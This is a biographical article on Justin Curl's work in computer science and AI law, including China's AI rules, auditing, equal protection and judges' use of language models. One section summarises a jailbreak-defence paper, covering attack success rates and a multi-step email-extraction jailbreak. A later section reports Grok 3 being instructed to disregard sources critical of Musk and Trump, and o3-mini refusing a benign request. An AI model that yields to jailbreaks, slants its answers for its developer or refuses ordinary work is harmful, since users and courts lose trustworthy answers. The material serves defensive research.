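# Justin Curl: from computer science at Princeton to Harvard Law School and writing on AI and law

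## Computer science at Princeton and research in China, 2018–2023

Justin Curl is an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and law who trained as a computer scientist before law school. Much of his work is about whether judges should use large language models to interpret legal texts, and whether AI will make legal help cheaper. Large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to prompts. Curl has published several articles in Lawfare, an American online publication on law, national security and technology that also issues research papers and podcasts. He wrote one of them, a 2026 report on the cost of legal services, with the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Curl said on his website, as it appeared in June 2026, that he was finishing a J.D. at Harvard Law School, the three-year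 graduate degree that qualifies most American lawyers.

### Princeton and the thesis

Curl was in Princeton's Class of 2022. He graduated magna cum laude with a B.S.E., an engineering bachelor's degree, in computer science, according to the profile *Justin Curl* from the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society. Narayanan, then an associate professor of computer science, advised his senior thesis. By February 2026 Narayanan was directing Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), according to the Lawfare podcast episode *Why AI Won’t Revolutionize Law (At Least Not Yet)* (Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues, 2026). Curl's first policy writing was published through CITP.

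Curl's thesis, *Closing the Gap: Mitigating Performance Disparities without Diverse Training Data*, addresses a familiar problem in machine learning. A model trained mostly on examples from one group of people tends to make more mistakes on everyone else. The obvious fix is to gather more examples from the groups that the data lacks. Curl took on the harder task of shrinking the gap without collecting more data, as Princeton University's *Three Princeton seniors, two alumni awarded Schwarzman Scholarships* described the project while he was still working on it.

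That constraint is practical because new data costs money and somebody has to supply it. In 2023, Curl and a co-author wrote that collecting more diverse data may put undue burdens on minority groups. He returned to algorithmic bias in a 2025 article on the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution.

At Princeton, Curl also worked for two years as an assistant to Markus Prior, a professor of politics, on the project Time in Politics, which studied how ordinary people judge policies whose results take years to appear. Curl programmed much of the survey software, and Prior called him a "valued co-author". He also spent a summer as a business analyst at the consultancy McKinsey and interned at Blend, a banking software firm, and at Cellphire Therapeutics, a biotechnology company.

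In December 2021 Princeton announced that Curl had won a Schwarzman Scholarship, which pays for a one-year master's degree in global affairs at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His class had 151 scholars from 106 universities. In his application Curl wrote that AI would shape people's lives "without the input of human beings", and that he wanted developers to keep in mind the consequences for real people. In China he planned to study how the public and private sectors develop and control technology, and how policymakers and business leaders could agree on its acceptable uses. Narayanan recommended him for graduate study where computer science and social science overlap, and neither of them mentioned law in the announcement.

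### A reminder for ChatGPT

Curl started at Tsinghua in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was also an AI research intern at Microsoft Research Asia, and his best-documented technical work comes from this period. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi et al., 2023) proposed a simple protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an LLM give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. *Nature Machine Intelligence* received the paper in May 2023 and published it that December. Curl was the fourth of eight authors and gave Tsinghua as his affiliation. Two of the others, including the corresponding author, worked at Microsoft Research Asia.

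The idea came from psychology, where a self-reminder is a cue people set to help themselves stick to an intention. The defence places the user's question, unaltered, between two reminders. The first is an instruction to be a responsible ChatGPT, avoid harmful or misleading content and answer the following query responsibly. The second repeats the first part of that instruction. The team reasoned that if a user's text can push the model into an unsafe "mode", text around it might keep the model in a safe one. The company running a chatbot can add these reminders without retraining the model or having access to its inner workings.

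To test the defence, the team combined 58 jailbreak prompts with 10 harmful requests and ran each of the 580 combinations five times. The requests involved either misinformation or "toxic" tasks, such as writing scam emails or malicious software. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% |
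| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% |
| Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% |

The team took its prompts from a public collection and kept only those that worked on the undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time, so the 67% describes attacks already known to work fairly well. A user trying a jailbreak at random would have succeeded less often. The comparison between the two columns is still valid, since both use the same attacks.

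The reminder helped Vicuna much less than ChatGPT, removing only about a fifth of the successful attacks, against roughly 70% for ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers had built it on Meta's Llama model without an emphasis on training it to follow human values. Xie and colleagues concluded that a reminder works only if the model has already learned the values in question. The method can therefore strengthen safety training but can't replace it.

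In further experiments, a reminder only before the question protected better than one only after it, and using both worked best. Reminders in a praising tone worked slightly better than the plain version or a warning. The defence generally withstood two attacks that the team designed specifically against it. It was much less effective against a multi-step jailbreak designed to extract people's email addresses. For the more common addresses, the attack's success rate fell only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

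To check whether the reminder made ChatGPT worse at ordinary work, the team tested it on twelve standard language tasks, including summarizing and translation. Most scores barely changed. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 69.0%, was on a task that involves judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With the reminder, ChatGPT apparently became more cautious and chose "neither" too often. It also added statements about its own responsibility to some answers, which the paper lists as a drawback.

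All four models date from 2023, and the numbers are now out of date. In later work on defences that need no retraining, having a model review and revise its own answers gave strong protection, even in models without safety training, where the reminder had helped least.

### China's draft rules

Curl's first published writing on law and policy appeared while he was a student in Beijing. On April 11, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, proposed rules for generative AI. Five days later, Curl and Sihao Huang, a fellow Schwarzman Scholar with degrees in physics and electrical engineering from MIT, went through the draft article by article in *Decoding China’s ambitious generative AI regulations* (Huang and Curl, 2023), a post on CITP's blog, Freedom to Tinker. They linked to their own English translation of the draft. They thought American newspapers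 had covered it superficially, focusing too much on censorship and the speed of Chinese AI development and missing how much else it contained.

These were the main requirements they described:

- AI output must reflect "core socialist values", must be "accurate and true", and must not harm people's mental health or infringe intellectual property.
- Providers must take active steps against discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, gender and other categories.
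- Providers bear legal responsibility for what their models produce, and need a security assessment and government approval before they offer a model to users.
- Training data must exclude material that infringes intellectual property, must include private information only with the subject's consent, and must be authentic, accurate, objective and diverse.
- When a model produces forbidden content, the provider must filter it and also retrain the model within three months so that the problem does not recur.

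Huang and Curl put the most emphasis on technical difficulties. Nobody knew how to stop an LLM from making things up, so companies could not meet a rule that output must be true without solving an open research problem. The data rules looked nearly as hard to meet. Developers had trained models such as GPT-3 largely on text from across the web, including copyrighted books and personal information, and cleaning that data would be enormously expensive. It was also unclear how to measure whether data was "objective". They thought the retraining rule was more sensible because it was aimed at crude fixes, such as Baidu's chatbot Ernie refusing to answer anything about Xi Jinping.

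They also noticed that the draft covered services open to the public but not development work on models that no one had publicly deployed. Chinese laboratories could therefore have research models well ahead of anything the Chinese public could use. They were surprised by how much cost the regulator seemed willing to impose. They thought these costs might slow adoption but might also push companies to invest in more reliable and better-understood systems. They wrote that they would be "concerned, though not surprised" if other countries took China as a model.

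Much of this analysis depended on the rules being "fully enforced", and Huang and Curl pointed out that a 2021 ban on algorithmic discrimination in pricing and recommendations had disappeared between draft and enactment. China also loosened the generative AI rules before issuing the final version in July 2023, leaving more room for the technology to develop, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. The worry that other countries would copy the rules had some basis, at least in the press. The headline of Confino (2023), *China just gave the world a blueprint for reining in generative A.I*, presented the final rules as an example for other countries. A year after the draft, Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that the measures gave the Chinese public little protection,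 and argued that observers had overlooked how such laws help the industry by spreading information and coordinating its members. Zhang also wrote that much of the attention to China's AI rules had gone to their restrictive side and to the fear that they might hold back Chinese AI development, so the burden on companies that Huang and Curl stressed was a common concern.

### Advice to the White House

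The second policy piece addressed the US government. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside experts, had set up a working group on generative AI led by the physicist Laura Greene and the mathematician Terence Tao. In May 2023, PCAST (2023) asked the public for ideas of up to five pages and posed five questions, mostly about disinformation. Curl answered two of them in July with Huang and Edward Tian, who developed GPTZero, a tool for detecting AI-written text. The questions were how to stop malicious actors from using AI to manipulate citizens' beliefs, and how to keep AI-generated noise from drowning out the public's contact with its representatives.

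*Invitation for Public Input on Generative AI* (Tian, Curl and Huang, 2023) starts from the principle that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system or reading its output. Every method of telling them has a weakness. Platforms can ask users to label their own posts, but this relies on honesty. AI companies can log everything their models write and check suspicious text against the logs, but this is expensive and compromises privacy. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text, is reliable unless someone paraphrases the text or uses an open-source model that doesn't add one. Detection software such as GPTZero works with or without a watermark, but the authors conceded that it can't guarantee accuracy, especially as models improve. Account histories and other metadata can help, except when the writer is anonymous, as with some letters to Congress.

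Detectors also do harm when they make mistakes. The comment described students who were wrongly accused, and cited research in which detectors flagged non-native English speakers disproportionately often. Curl's thesis had dealt with the same problem of a system performing worse for some groups than for others.

Because no single method was good enough, the comment recommended layers of safeguards, so that one could catch what another missed. Someone spreading AI-written propaganda has to get a capable model, open an account, post the text and find readers, and the government could make each step harder. It could require safeguards in commercial models, though the comment noted that jailbreaks might still defeat them. It could also make platforms responsible for reducing the number of bots, checking at the time of posting whether a person typed the text, and labeling AI content for readers.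 Where detection systems disagreed, the platform would mark the post as "in dispute" and the writer could appeal.

Tian had a commercial interest in this advice because he was building a business on AI detection. The comment included a picture of a new GPTZero feature that did the kind of checking it recommended for platforms. It disclosed this connection and acknowledged how often detectors fail.

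The comment's author note listed Curl as a researcher on AI security and governance at both CITP and Microsoft Research Asia. His later technical paper on the social effects of federated learning, a way of training a shared model while each participant keeps its own data, appeared in the *Chinese Journal of Sociology* in 2025. His main contact at CITP was Mihir Kshirsagar, who worked with him on AI governance and had suggested edits to the China post. In that post, Curl and Huang had hoped that China's security assessments would draw on research into auditing AI models. The following year, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) argued in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* that existing audit procedures could not deal with the problems generative AI raises. By then Curl listed Harvard Law School as his affiliation.

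## Harvard Law School and work for a state attorney general, 2023–2025

Curl is in Harvard Law School's Class of 2026, so he would have started the three-year J.D. in fall 2023, soon after his year in Beijing. He took part in the school's Cyberlaw Clinic, where students do supervised legal work for clients on technology questions. A Berkman Klein news feed identified him as a clinic student in May 2025, when it linked to an article by Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*. The Berkman Klein Center also lists him as a member of its "community", a looser tie than a fellowship or a job. It scheduled a discussion of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's central AI policy document, with him and Alan Raul for November 2025. Curl also lists a summer as an associate at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a New York corporate law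 firm, but gives no year.

While at law school, he worked as Technology Law and Policy Advisor to the New Mexico Attorney General. The dates are unclear. Lawfare's biography describes him as "currently" in the post, but the same text appears under articles he published in October 2024 and December 2025, so it is weak evidence of when he held the job. By June 2026, his own website listed the job as a past one.

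According to his Berkman Klein Center profile, the job included drafting bills on deepfakes and data privacy, briefing legislators and helping with child safety lawsuits that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered. The profile names neither the bills nor the lawsuits, so it doesn't show whether anything he drafted became law. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought prominent cases of this kind against Meta in December 2023 and Snap in September 2024, accusing both of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation on their platforms. Curl's later slides, *AI Policy and the Legal System*, use New Mexico v. Meta as an example of a state applying general consumer protection law to a technology company, but they don't connect him with the case.

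### Discrimination that nobody intended

The Lawfare biography lists three research interests: algorithmic bias under the Fourteenth Amendment, "binary searches" under the Fourth, and judges' use of AI. The first led to "Foreseeably Discriminatory: Modernizing the Equal Protection Clause for AI Systems", which the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published in 2025.

When a policy doesn't mention race, the Supreme Court requires people who challenge it under the Equal Protection Clause to prove that the government meant to discriminate. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) summarizes the leading case, Washington v. Davis (1976). Black applicants to the Washington, D.C. police challenged a verbal test that they passed less often than white applicants did. They won in a federal appeals court but lost in the Supreme Court, which said it had never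 struck down a law merely for affecting "a greater proportion of one race than of another". Unequal results can count as evidence of intent, but they are rarely enough on their own.

Three years later, the Court made the rule stricter in Personnel Administrator v. Feeney. It upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs, although nearly all the state's veterans were men and the legislature must have known the law would harm women. The challengers had to show that the legislature chose the policy at least partly "because of" that harm, not merely "in spite of" it.

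Suppose a police department today replaces its written test with a machine learning model trained on the careers of past recruits. Nobody gives the model information about race. It learns to favour applicants who resemble officers whom earlier supervisors rated highly, and some of those supervisors were biased. The model approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of equally able Black applicants.

It's hard to find a discriminatory purpose here. The supervisors may have had one, but they didn't make the hiring decision. The developer wanted accurate predictions, and the department wanted to save time. The model has no purpose in the Court's sense. Yet anyone could have discovered the gap beforehand by running the model on old applications and counting the results, which is much easier than finding out what an examiner was thinking. Under Feeney, the department could run that test, see the gap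 and still use the model, as long as it did so for a reason other than the gap.

As the article's title indicates, Curl's remedy depends on whether the discrimination was foreseeable. This would work somewhat like negligence law, which holds people liable for harms they should have expected. In the example, a court would ask whether a careful department would have foreseen the gap, without having to search for a hidden motive. The department would also have a reason to test the model, whereas under the present rule it benefits from not testing.

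Curl had relied on foreseeability before, in the auditing chapter he wrote with Mökander and Kshirsagar. They argued that developers must take precautions against "reasonably foreseeable" risks even when other companies adapt their models. They gave the example of commercial systems that identified gender from photographs and made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved these systems after researchers published the results. Curl and his co-authors took this to suggest that the main problem had been poor risk management, not an inherent obstacle.

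Rejected police applicants could also sue under federal employment law, which covers unequal results that an employer can't justify. In a current case, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, sued the software company Workday after employers using its screening system had rejected him for every job, sometimes at two in the morning. A federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let his claims about unequal effects proceed. Employment law doesn't cover government decisions about bail or about whom the police investigate. The Constitution matters more for those decisions, and under it only the intent rule applies.

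A serious difficulty with a foreseeability rule is that once the department knows about the gap, it has to fix it, and the direct way is to set a lower pass mark for Black applicants. That would treat individuals differently by race, which the Court almost never allows. Even milder steps are risky. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well. Justice Antonin Scalia separately questioned whether laws against unequal effects are compatible with equal protection. If they are not, a foreseeability rule could require the department to violate the Equal Protection Clause.

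One partial answer is for a department to compare several models before using any and choose one with a smaller gap, so that no applicant gets a different pass mark because of race. Curl's undergraduate thesis had looked for technical ways to shrink such gaps. But it's uncertain whether today's Court would accept even this, and a foreseeability rule would also have to get past both Davis and Feeney. In September 2026, Banks, Charles and colleagues still judged current doctrine poorly equipped for the ways AI may reinforce inequality between groups, in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*.

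### Searches that reveal only a yes or a no

Curl's second subject also involves a legal rule that looks different when applied to work done by software. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant or some ground for suspicion before they search a person's belongings. One reason is that a search exposes innocent private things along with evidence of crime. A binary search avoids this because it reveals to the police only whether something illegal is present, as Simmons (2005) defined it in *The Two Unanswered Questions of Illinois v. Caballes*.

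The standard example is a drug-sniffing dog. In Illinois v. Caballes (2005), the Supreme Court held that police may walk the dog around a car during a lawful traffic stop without any reason to suspect drugs. The Court reasoned that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in illegal drugs, so a technique that reveals nothing else doesn't invade privacy. Simmons argued that the decision cleared the way for widespread, indiscriminate use of such techniques. He later wrote a book chapter on the subject, *Binary Searches and the Potential for 100 Percent Enforcement* (2019). A program that compares files with a list of known illegal images could check every phone in the country, whereas a dog can check only one car at a time.

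Curl presented his paper on May 30, 2025 at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference (PLSC), a workshop where each paper has a commentator, in his case Susan Freiwald. His website gives the title as "Revisiting the Binary Search Doctrine", and the programme from PLSC (2025) has "Judging Binary Searches". In the programme's summary, Curl wants every judge who considers such a technique to answer four questions:

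1. Who knows that the authorities are using it?
2. What happens when it makes a mistake?
3. How often do they use it?
4. On whom do they use it?

The Caballes reasoning leaves most of this out because it covers only a single search and assumes that the search works as intended. Justice David Souter objected to that assumption in his dissent, calling the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction" and citing a study in which dogs gave false alerts in 12.5% to 60% of tests. A false alert usually leads to a full search of someone who has done nothing wrong.

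The second and third questions should be considered together. Suppose a program scans ten million phones, a thousand of which contain illegal images. It finds all thousand and wrongly flags only one in a thousand innocent phones. That is far more accurate than any dog, but it still puts about 10,000 innocent people under suspicion, ten for every guilty one. The same program used on a single suspect's phone would almost never make such a mistake.

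The first question matters because people can't challenge a technique they have never heard of. The fourth leads back to equal protection. If police scan only some neighbourhoods, only the people who live there face false alarms, however accurate the program is.

Courts already face a version of this problem. At the same conference, the legal scholar Orin Kerr presented a paper about government searches of huge databases. He noted that lower courts disagree about whether the size of such a search depends on the whole database, the filter or only the results. Counting only the results would bring a database search close to a binary one. Curl's questions cover what a judge should find out, but they don't settle how many errors or how much secrecy would make a technique unconstitutional.

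### Who audits, who pays and what the words mean

Curl's shorter policy pieces from these years deal with the practical details of ideas that already had many supporters. The auditing chapter appeared in 2025 in the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Edward Elgar. Mökander and colleagues based it on a 2023 journal article that Mökander had written with three other researchers, so the basic scheme predates Curl's involvement.

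The scheme has three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops a model, including how it collects data and who is responsible when something fails. A model audit tests the model before other companies build on it, for example by checking whether people can extract private training data. An application audit examines a finished product and its effects on users, and continues after release. Each audit supplies information for the others. If a model audit finds a weakness, the application audit can check whether the product's developer took it into account.

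Discrimination shows why one layer isn't enough. A model audit can trace a bias to the training data, but whether the bias amounts to unjust discrimination depends on how someone uses the model and on local law, so that question is left to the application audit. Mökander and colleagues wanted every developer of these models to undergo the first two audits, and recommended application audits more selectively. They insisted on outside auditors, since companies can ignore their own staff's advice when it threatens profits. They acknowledged that an auditing firm has a reason to go easy on a developer that chooses and pays it, but they didn't choose among the alternatives.

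In October 2024, Lawfare published *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024). Researchers, politicians and executives had proposed many new international bodies for AI, some with budgets above $100 billion, but often had not said where the money would come from. Curl looked at the budgets of 20 existing organizations and estimated what a new one would cost per year, depending on what it was meant to do.

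| Job of the organization | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million–$50 million |
| Coordinating policy | $50 million–$500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million–$500 million |
| Managing risks and responding to crises | $100 million–$1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion–$10 billion |
| Sharing AI's benefits | $1 billion–$10 billion |

Each range spans a factor of ten, and Curl called the existing budgets "imperfect proxies". He also doubted that money was always the main obstacle. A country that can set its own standards and export controls with a few allies has little reason to defer to an international inspector, however well funded.

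Most importantly, he recommended that the organization be able to do its core work even if every voluntary donation stopped. He pointed to the World Health Organization, which gets over 75% of its budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers thought it had declared the coronavirus an emergency too slowly for fear of offending China. An AI organization would be in a worse position, because almost any important decision would upset either China or the United States. Curl therefore preferred compulsory fees that rise with the benefit each member gets. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, such a rule would charge Italy more than Germany because Italians make up 16.1% of the personnel and Germans 9.3%.

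He also suggested the organization could earn money by auditing AI companies. About 45 companies paying roughly $200,000 each would bring in around $10 million a year. By his estimates, that is at most a fifth of what enforcing standards would cost, so the fees could only supplement what members pay.

By December 2025, California had enacted AI laws. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) argued in Lawfare that the laws' effect would depend on a few vague terms. He wanted state officials to clarify those terms before the laws took effect, because otherwise companies would have to guess what they meant and courts would spend years sorting out the results. He and Huang had raised a similar worry in 2023 about Chinese rules that required "objective" data.

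The most technical of the terms was "frontier model". SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks, defines it as a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training and any fine-tuning, the extra training with which a company adapts an existing model. Curl noted that Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a model that its Chinese developer, Alibaba, lets anyone download. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, the law might treat Airbnb as a frontier developer. Airbnb might not be able to find out whether it was one, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much computing Qwen took. But if the law didn't count the original training, a company could adapt a very capable model and escape the law.

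Curl proposed counting all the computing but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. He admitted that this limit has its own ambiguities. He also assumed that California's Department of Technology could update the definition, but under SB 53 the department recommends changes, so the legislature would probably have to adopt them.

He found similar gaps elsewhere:

- **SB 243** requires chatbot companies to take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit conversations with minors. Courts often judge what is reasonable by what the industry already does, which gives companies little incentive to do better. Curl wanted official guidance that put blocking harmful material first, even if chatbots then refused some legitimate requests.
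- **AB 853** requires large platforms to label AI-generated content where "technically feasible". A screenshot can strip out the hidden data that identifies an image as AI-made, so a platform could argue that labeling it is no longer feasible. Curl suggested that the attorney general regularly review which methods have become practical and give companies perhaps 12 to 18 months to adopt them.
- **AB 621**, on pornographic deepfakes, requires written consent that describes the material. Curl saw two possible readings, one in which consent without the proper form never counts and one in which the form is only evidence. He asked the attorney general to explain when he would prosecute.

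Curl thought the state would need to employ technologists to write such guidance, and California's attorney general had already announced plans to hire some. Curl's job in New Mexico was close to what he was recommending.

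## The 2025 article with Peter Henderson on judges and language models

On May 22, 2025, Lawfare published "Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text" by Curl and colleagues. They argued that judges shouldn't ask an LLM what the words of a law or contract ordinarily mean, because the company that makes the model can shape the answer. Curl was in law school at the time and, according to Lawfare, was advising New Mexico's attorney general.

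His three co-authors also worked on both computing and law. Peter Henderson, an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton, has a law degree and a doctorate. Kart Kandula had a law degree from Yale and was working on a computer science Ph.D. at Princeton. Faiz Surani was a data scientist at Stanford's RegLab, where he studied uses of AI in law and government.

Henderson was at Princeton by fall 2024, when he taught the course *Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy* (Princeton University, 2024). Curl had graduated two years earlier. Neither Curl's website nor his Berkman Klein Center profile mentions Henderson. The article shows that the two worked together, but not that Curl belonged to Henderson's research group. As of June 2026, Curl's website listed no law review version of the article.

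Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman also thank Curl for research assistance in another Harvard paper on judges and LLMs, *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. The paper is undated but cites a message of July 16, 2025, so they finished it after the Lawfare article appeared. They argue that an ordinary chat window hides how much LLM answers vary because it shows one answer from one model.

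### The trampoline, the robbery and the hot car

*Ordinary Meaning and Plain Meaning* (Basile, 2024) defines ordinary meaning as what a reasonable English speaker would take a text to mean in everyday communication. Basile distinguishes it from plain meaning, a judgment that the text is clear. A judge can therefore look for a word's ordinary meaning and still find the text unclear.

Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit had this trouble in Snell v. United Specialty Insurance, in May 2024. The dispute was about whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. Newsom spent hours on the word and found dictionaries little help. For example, if landscaping has to make a place look better, regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement doesn't count, but Newsom had regraded his own yard and was sure that was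 landscaping. He and a clerk asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The court decided the case on other grounds, so the answers couldn't have changed the result, but Newsom wrote a separate opinion saying that LLMs had promise.

Newsom went further that September in United States v. Deleon. A man had robbed a convenience store at gunpoint without touching the cashier, who stood across the counter. Federal guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Earlier decisions required the court to count this as restraint, and Newsom followed them, although he thought they had misread the phrase's ordinary meaning.

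Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means, according to *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The answers varied slightly in wording but had the same core meaning. Newsom found this reassuring, since people would also phrase their answers differently. But he typed the same question every time, so he learned little about whether rewording it would have changed the answers.

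In February 2025, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals decided Ross v. United States, an animal cruelty case. Judge Joshua Deahl asked ChatGPT whether more than an hour in a car in 98-degree heat would harm a dog, and he used the output to support his dissent (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, 2026). Judge Vijay Shanker, writing for the court, rejected ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge. In a concurrence, Judge John Howard was more hopeful about courts using AI, provided they dealt with security and privacy.

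Ross fits the article's argument less well than Newsom's opinions do, because Deahl asked what people know about heat and dogs, not what a word means. Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, also treats the case as separate from the interpretation of legal texts.

### How a company can steer the answers

Curl and colleagues begin with the control that developers openly exercise. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, trained a model to follow a written list of principles, drawn partly from the UN Declaration of Human Rights. Many of the principles are uncontroversial, but Curl and colleagues are concerned that a private company chose them.

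Their sharpest example is Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Outsiders discovered an instruction for it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's head of engineering blamed an employee who hadn't asked permission, and said the company had reversed the change. Grok later brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

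Curl and colleagues also ran a small experiment on o3-mini, an OpenAI model. They asked it for existing laws that could inspire a law aimed narrowly at large technology companies like OpenAI, and it refused. When they asked about Anthropic instead, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

The Grok case is good evidence that a single employee can change a model's answers for all its users. Outsiders found the instruction, but Curl and colleagues reply that subtler changes would be much harder to detect. The o3-mini refusal is weaker evidence, because LLMs sometimes refuse harmless requests for no obvious reason, and an informal comparison can't show that OpenAI meant to protect itself.

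Neither example involves the meaning of a legal term, and the article describes no case in which a company changed how its model reads a statute or contract. Curl and colleagues argue that xAI could train a model to favour Musk's companies in their many lawsuits without anyone noticing. A judge who consults several companies' models, as Newsom did, has some protection, because xAI can't alter Claude. Consulting several models wouldn't help when AI companies share an interest, as in a dispute over copyright in training data.

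According to Nielsen and colleagues, Newsom also listed in Snell the risk that lawyers, judges and would-be litigants might try to manipulate LLMs. Curl and colleagues were more worried about manipulation by the developers.

### Post-training and the word "delve"

Even a company with no wish to influence judges may move its model away from ordinary usage. In pre-training, developers train an LLM to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. At this stage, the model doesn't reliably answer questions. Given "What is landscaping?", it may continue with "What is hiking? What is baseball?" or reply with an insult, as an internet commenter might. Post-training then teaches it to be helpful and polite, using examples from a fairly small number of academics, industry researchers and foreign data workers, and increasingly from other LLMs.

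Newsom's case for LLMs was that pre-training on everything from Hemingway novels to gossip rags lets them predict how ordinary people use words. Curl and his colleagues answer that post-training greatly changes the responses a judge gets from a chatbot. Their example is "delve", a word some users noticed ChatGPT using much more often than Americans do. They attribute this to post-training data from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal and business English.

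If that explanation is right, post-training can change which words a model chooses, but that doesn't mean the model misunderstands them. Someone who says "delve" too often may still know what Americans mean by "landscaping". The argument needs evidence that post-training makes a model worse at predicting how ordinary people understand a term, and a later experiment partly suggests otherwise.

### From judges to companies

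If companies shape the answers, a judge who relies on an LLM lets a company do part of the judging. Some judges want an outside source because it would limit their own discretion. Curl and colleagues argue that an LLM only moves the discretion to the people who design the model, who have no constitutional role and don't answer to the public. Narayanan also defended human judging on a 2026 Lawfare podcast with Curl.

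Pruss and Allen argue that judges still exercise discretion when they use an LLM to infer ordinary meaning. A judge has to pick a model, word the question and decide how much weight to give the answer. Both arguments can be true. According to a study that Nielsen and colleagues describe, judges in a court in Shenzhen, China, decided the outcome first and then asked an LLM to justify it. Those judges still decided the cases, but the LLM made it easier for them to overlook mistakes in their reasoning.

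Gur-Arieh and colleagues also worry about authority passing to model designers, but they have another objection that applies even if nobody has steered the model. They argue that asking an LLM whether a trampoline is landscaping assumes there is one right answer. When a word has several reasonable meanings, they expect a judge to weigh them and give public reasons that others can criticize or appeal.

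Judges already rely on help, and Curl and colleagues consider three comparisons:

- **Law clerks** do research and even draft opinions. But judges vet, hire and employ them, and most would be unhappy to find a clerk taking instructions from OpenAI.
- **Dictionaries** define a word in general and can't say whether it covers a trampoline. An LLM can answer the specific question, so a judge is more likely to defer to it.
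- **Corpus linguistics**, in which researchers search large collections of text to see how people use a word, can deal with context. It is also slow, expensive and technically confusing, whereas anyone can open ChatGPT and ask.

The reply about clerks concerns who controls the helper. For dictionaries and corpus linguistics, the reply is mostly that LLMs are more tempting. Newsom had listed the features that make them tempting, context and easy access, among the advantages of LLMs. In *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, advocates of corpus linguistics replied to him that their tools still had the advantage.

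Newsom asked courts only to consider treating LLM answers as "additional datapoints", alongside dictionaries, sentence structure and canons, the traditional rules of thumb for reading legal texts. A judge who does this isn't treating the LLM as the "oracle" that Curl and colleagues warn against. But an extra data point matters most when the others are inconclusive, as the dictionaries were in Snell. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to LLMs mainly in such hard cases, where the models may be more likely to fail.

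Curl and colleagues accept some other uses. They think LLMs can assist with legal drafting, and that tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research can be excellent for compiling historical sources on a word's meaning. A judge can read and check those sources. The company behind the tool still influences which sources it finds, so the objection to private control applies, though less strongly.

### Putting the question nine ways

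The Lawfare article included no systematic test of how LLMs read legal language. In October 2025, Purushothama, Min and colleagues reported one in *Prompting from the bench*. They tested Newsom's assumption that training on enormous amounts of text prepares a model to judge ordinary meaning. They did not study whether companies might steer the answers.

The team used 138 short scenarios about insurance claims. In one, a minor accident damages the GPS system in a man's car, and his policy covers car accessories. The question is whether ordinary English speakers would call the GPS an "accessory". An earlier study had put the scenarios to more than 1,300 people in the United States and collected about 30 answers for each scenario. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested a similar approach at a Supreme Court hearing, saying the most useful method might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers.

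Purushothama and colleagues gave each scenario to 15 models in nine forms. Some forms made only a tiny change, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policy covered the loss.

A model gave the same judgment in all nine forms in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. On the basic yes-or-no question, three models each gave the same answer to every scenario. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, matching the majority in 83% of scenarios after the team used the human data to choose the best cutoff between yes and no. Always answering that the policy covered the loss would have scored 61%.

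GPT-4 was also sometimes confidently wrong. In one scenario, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage.

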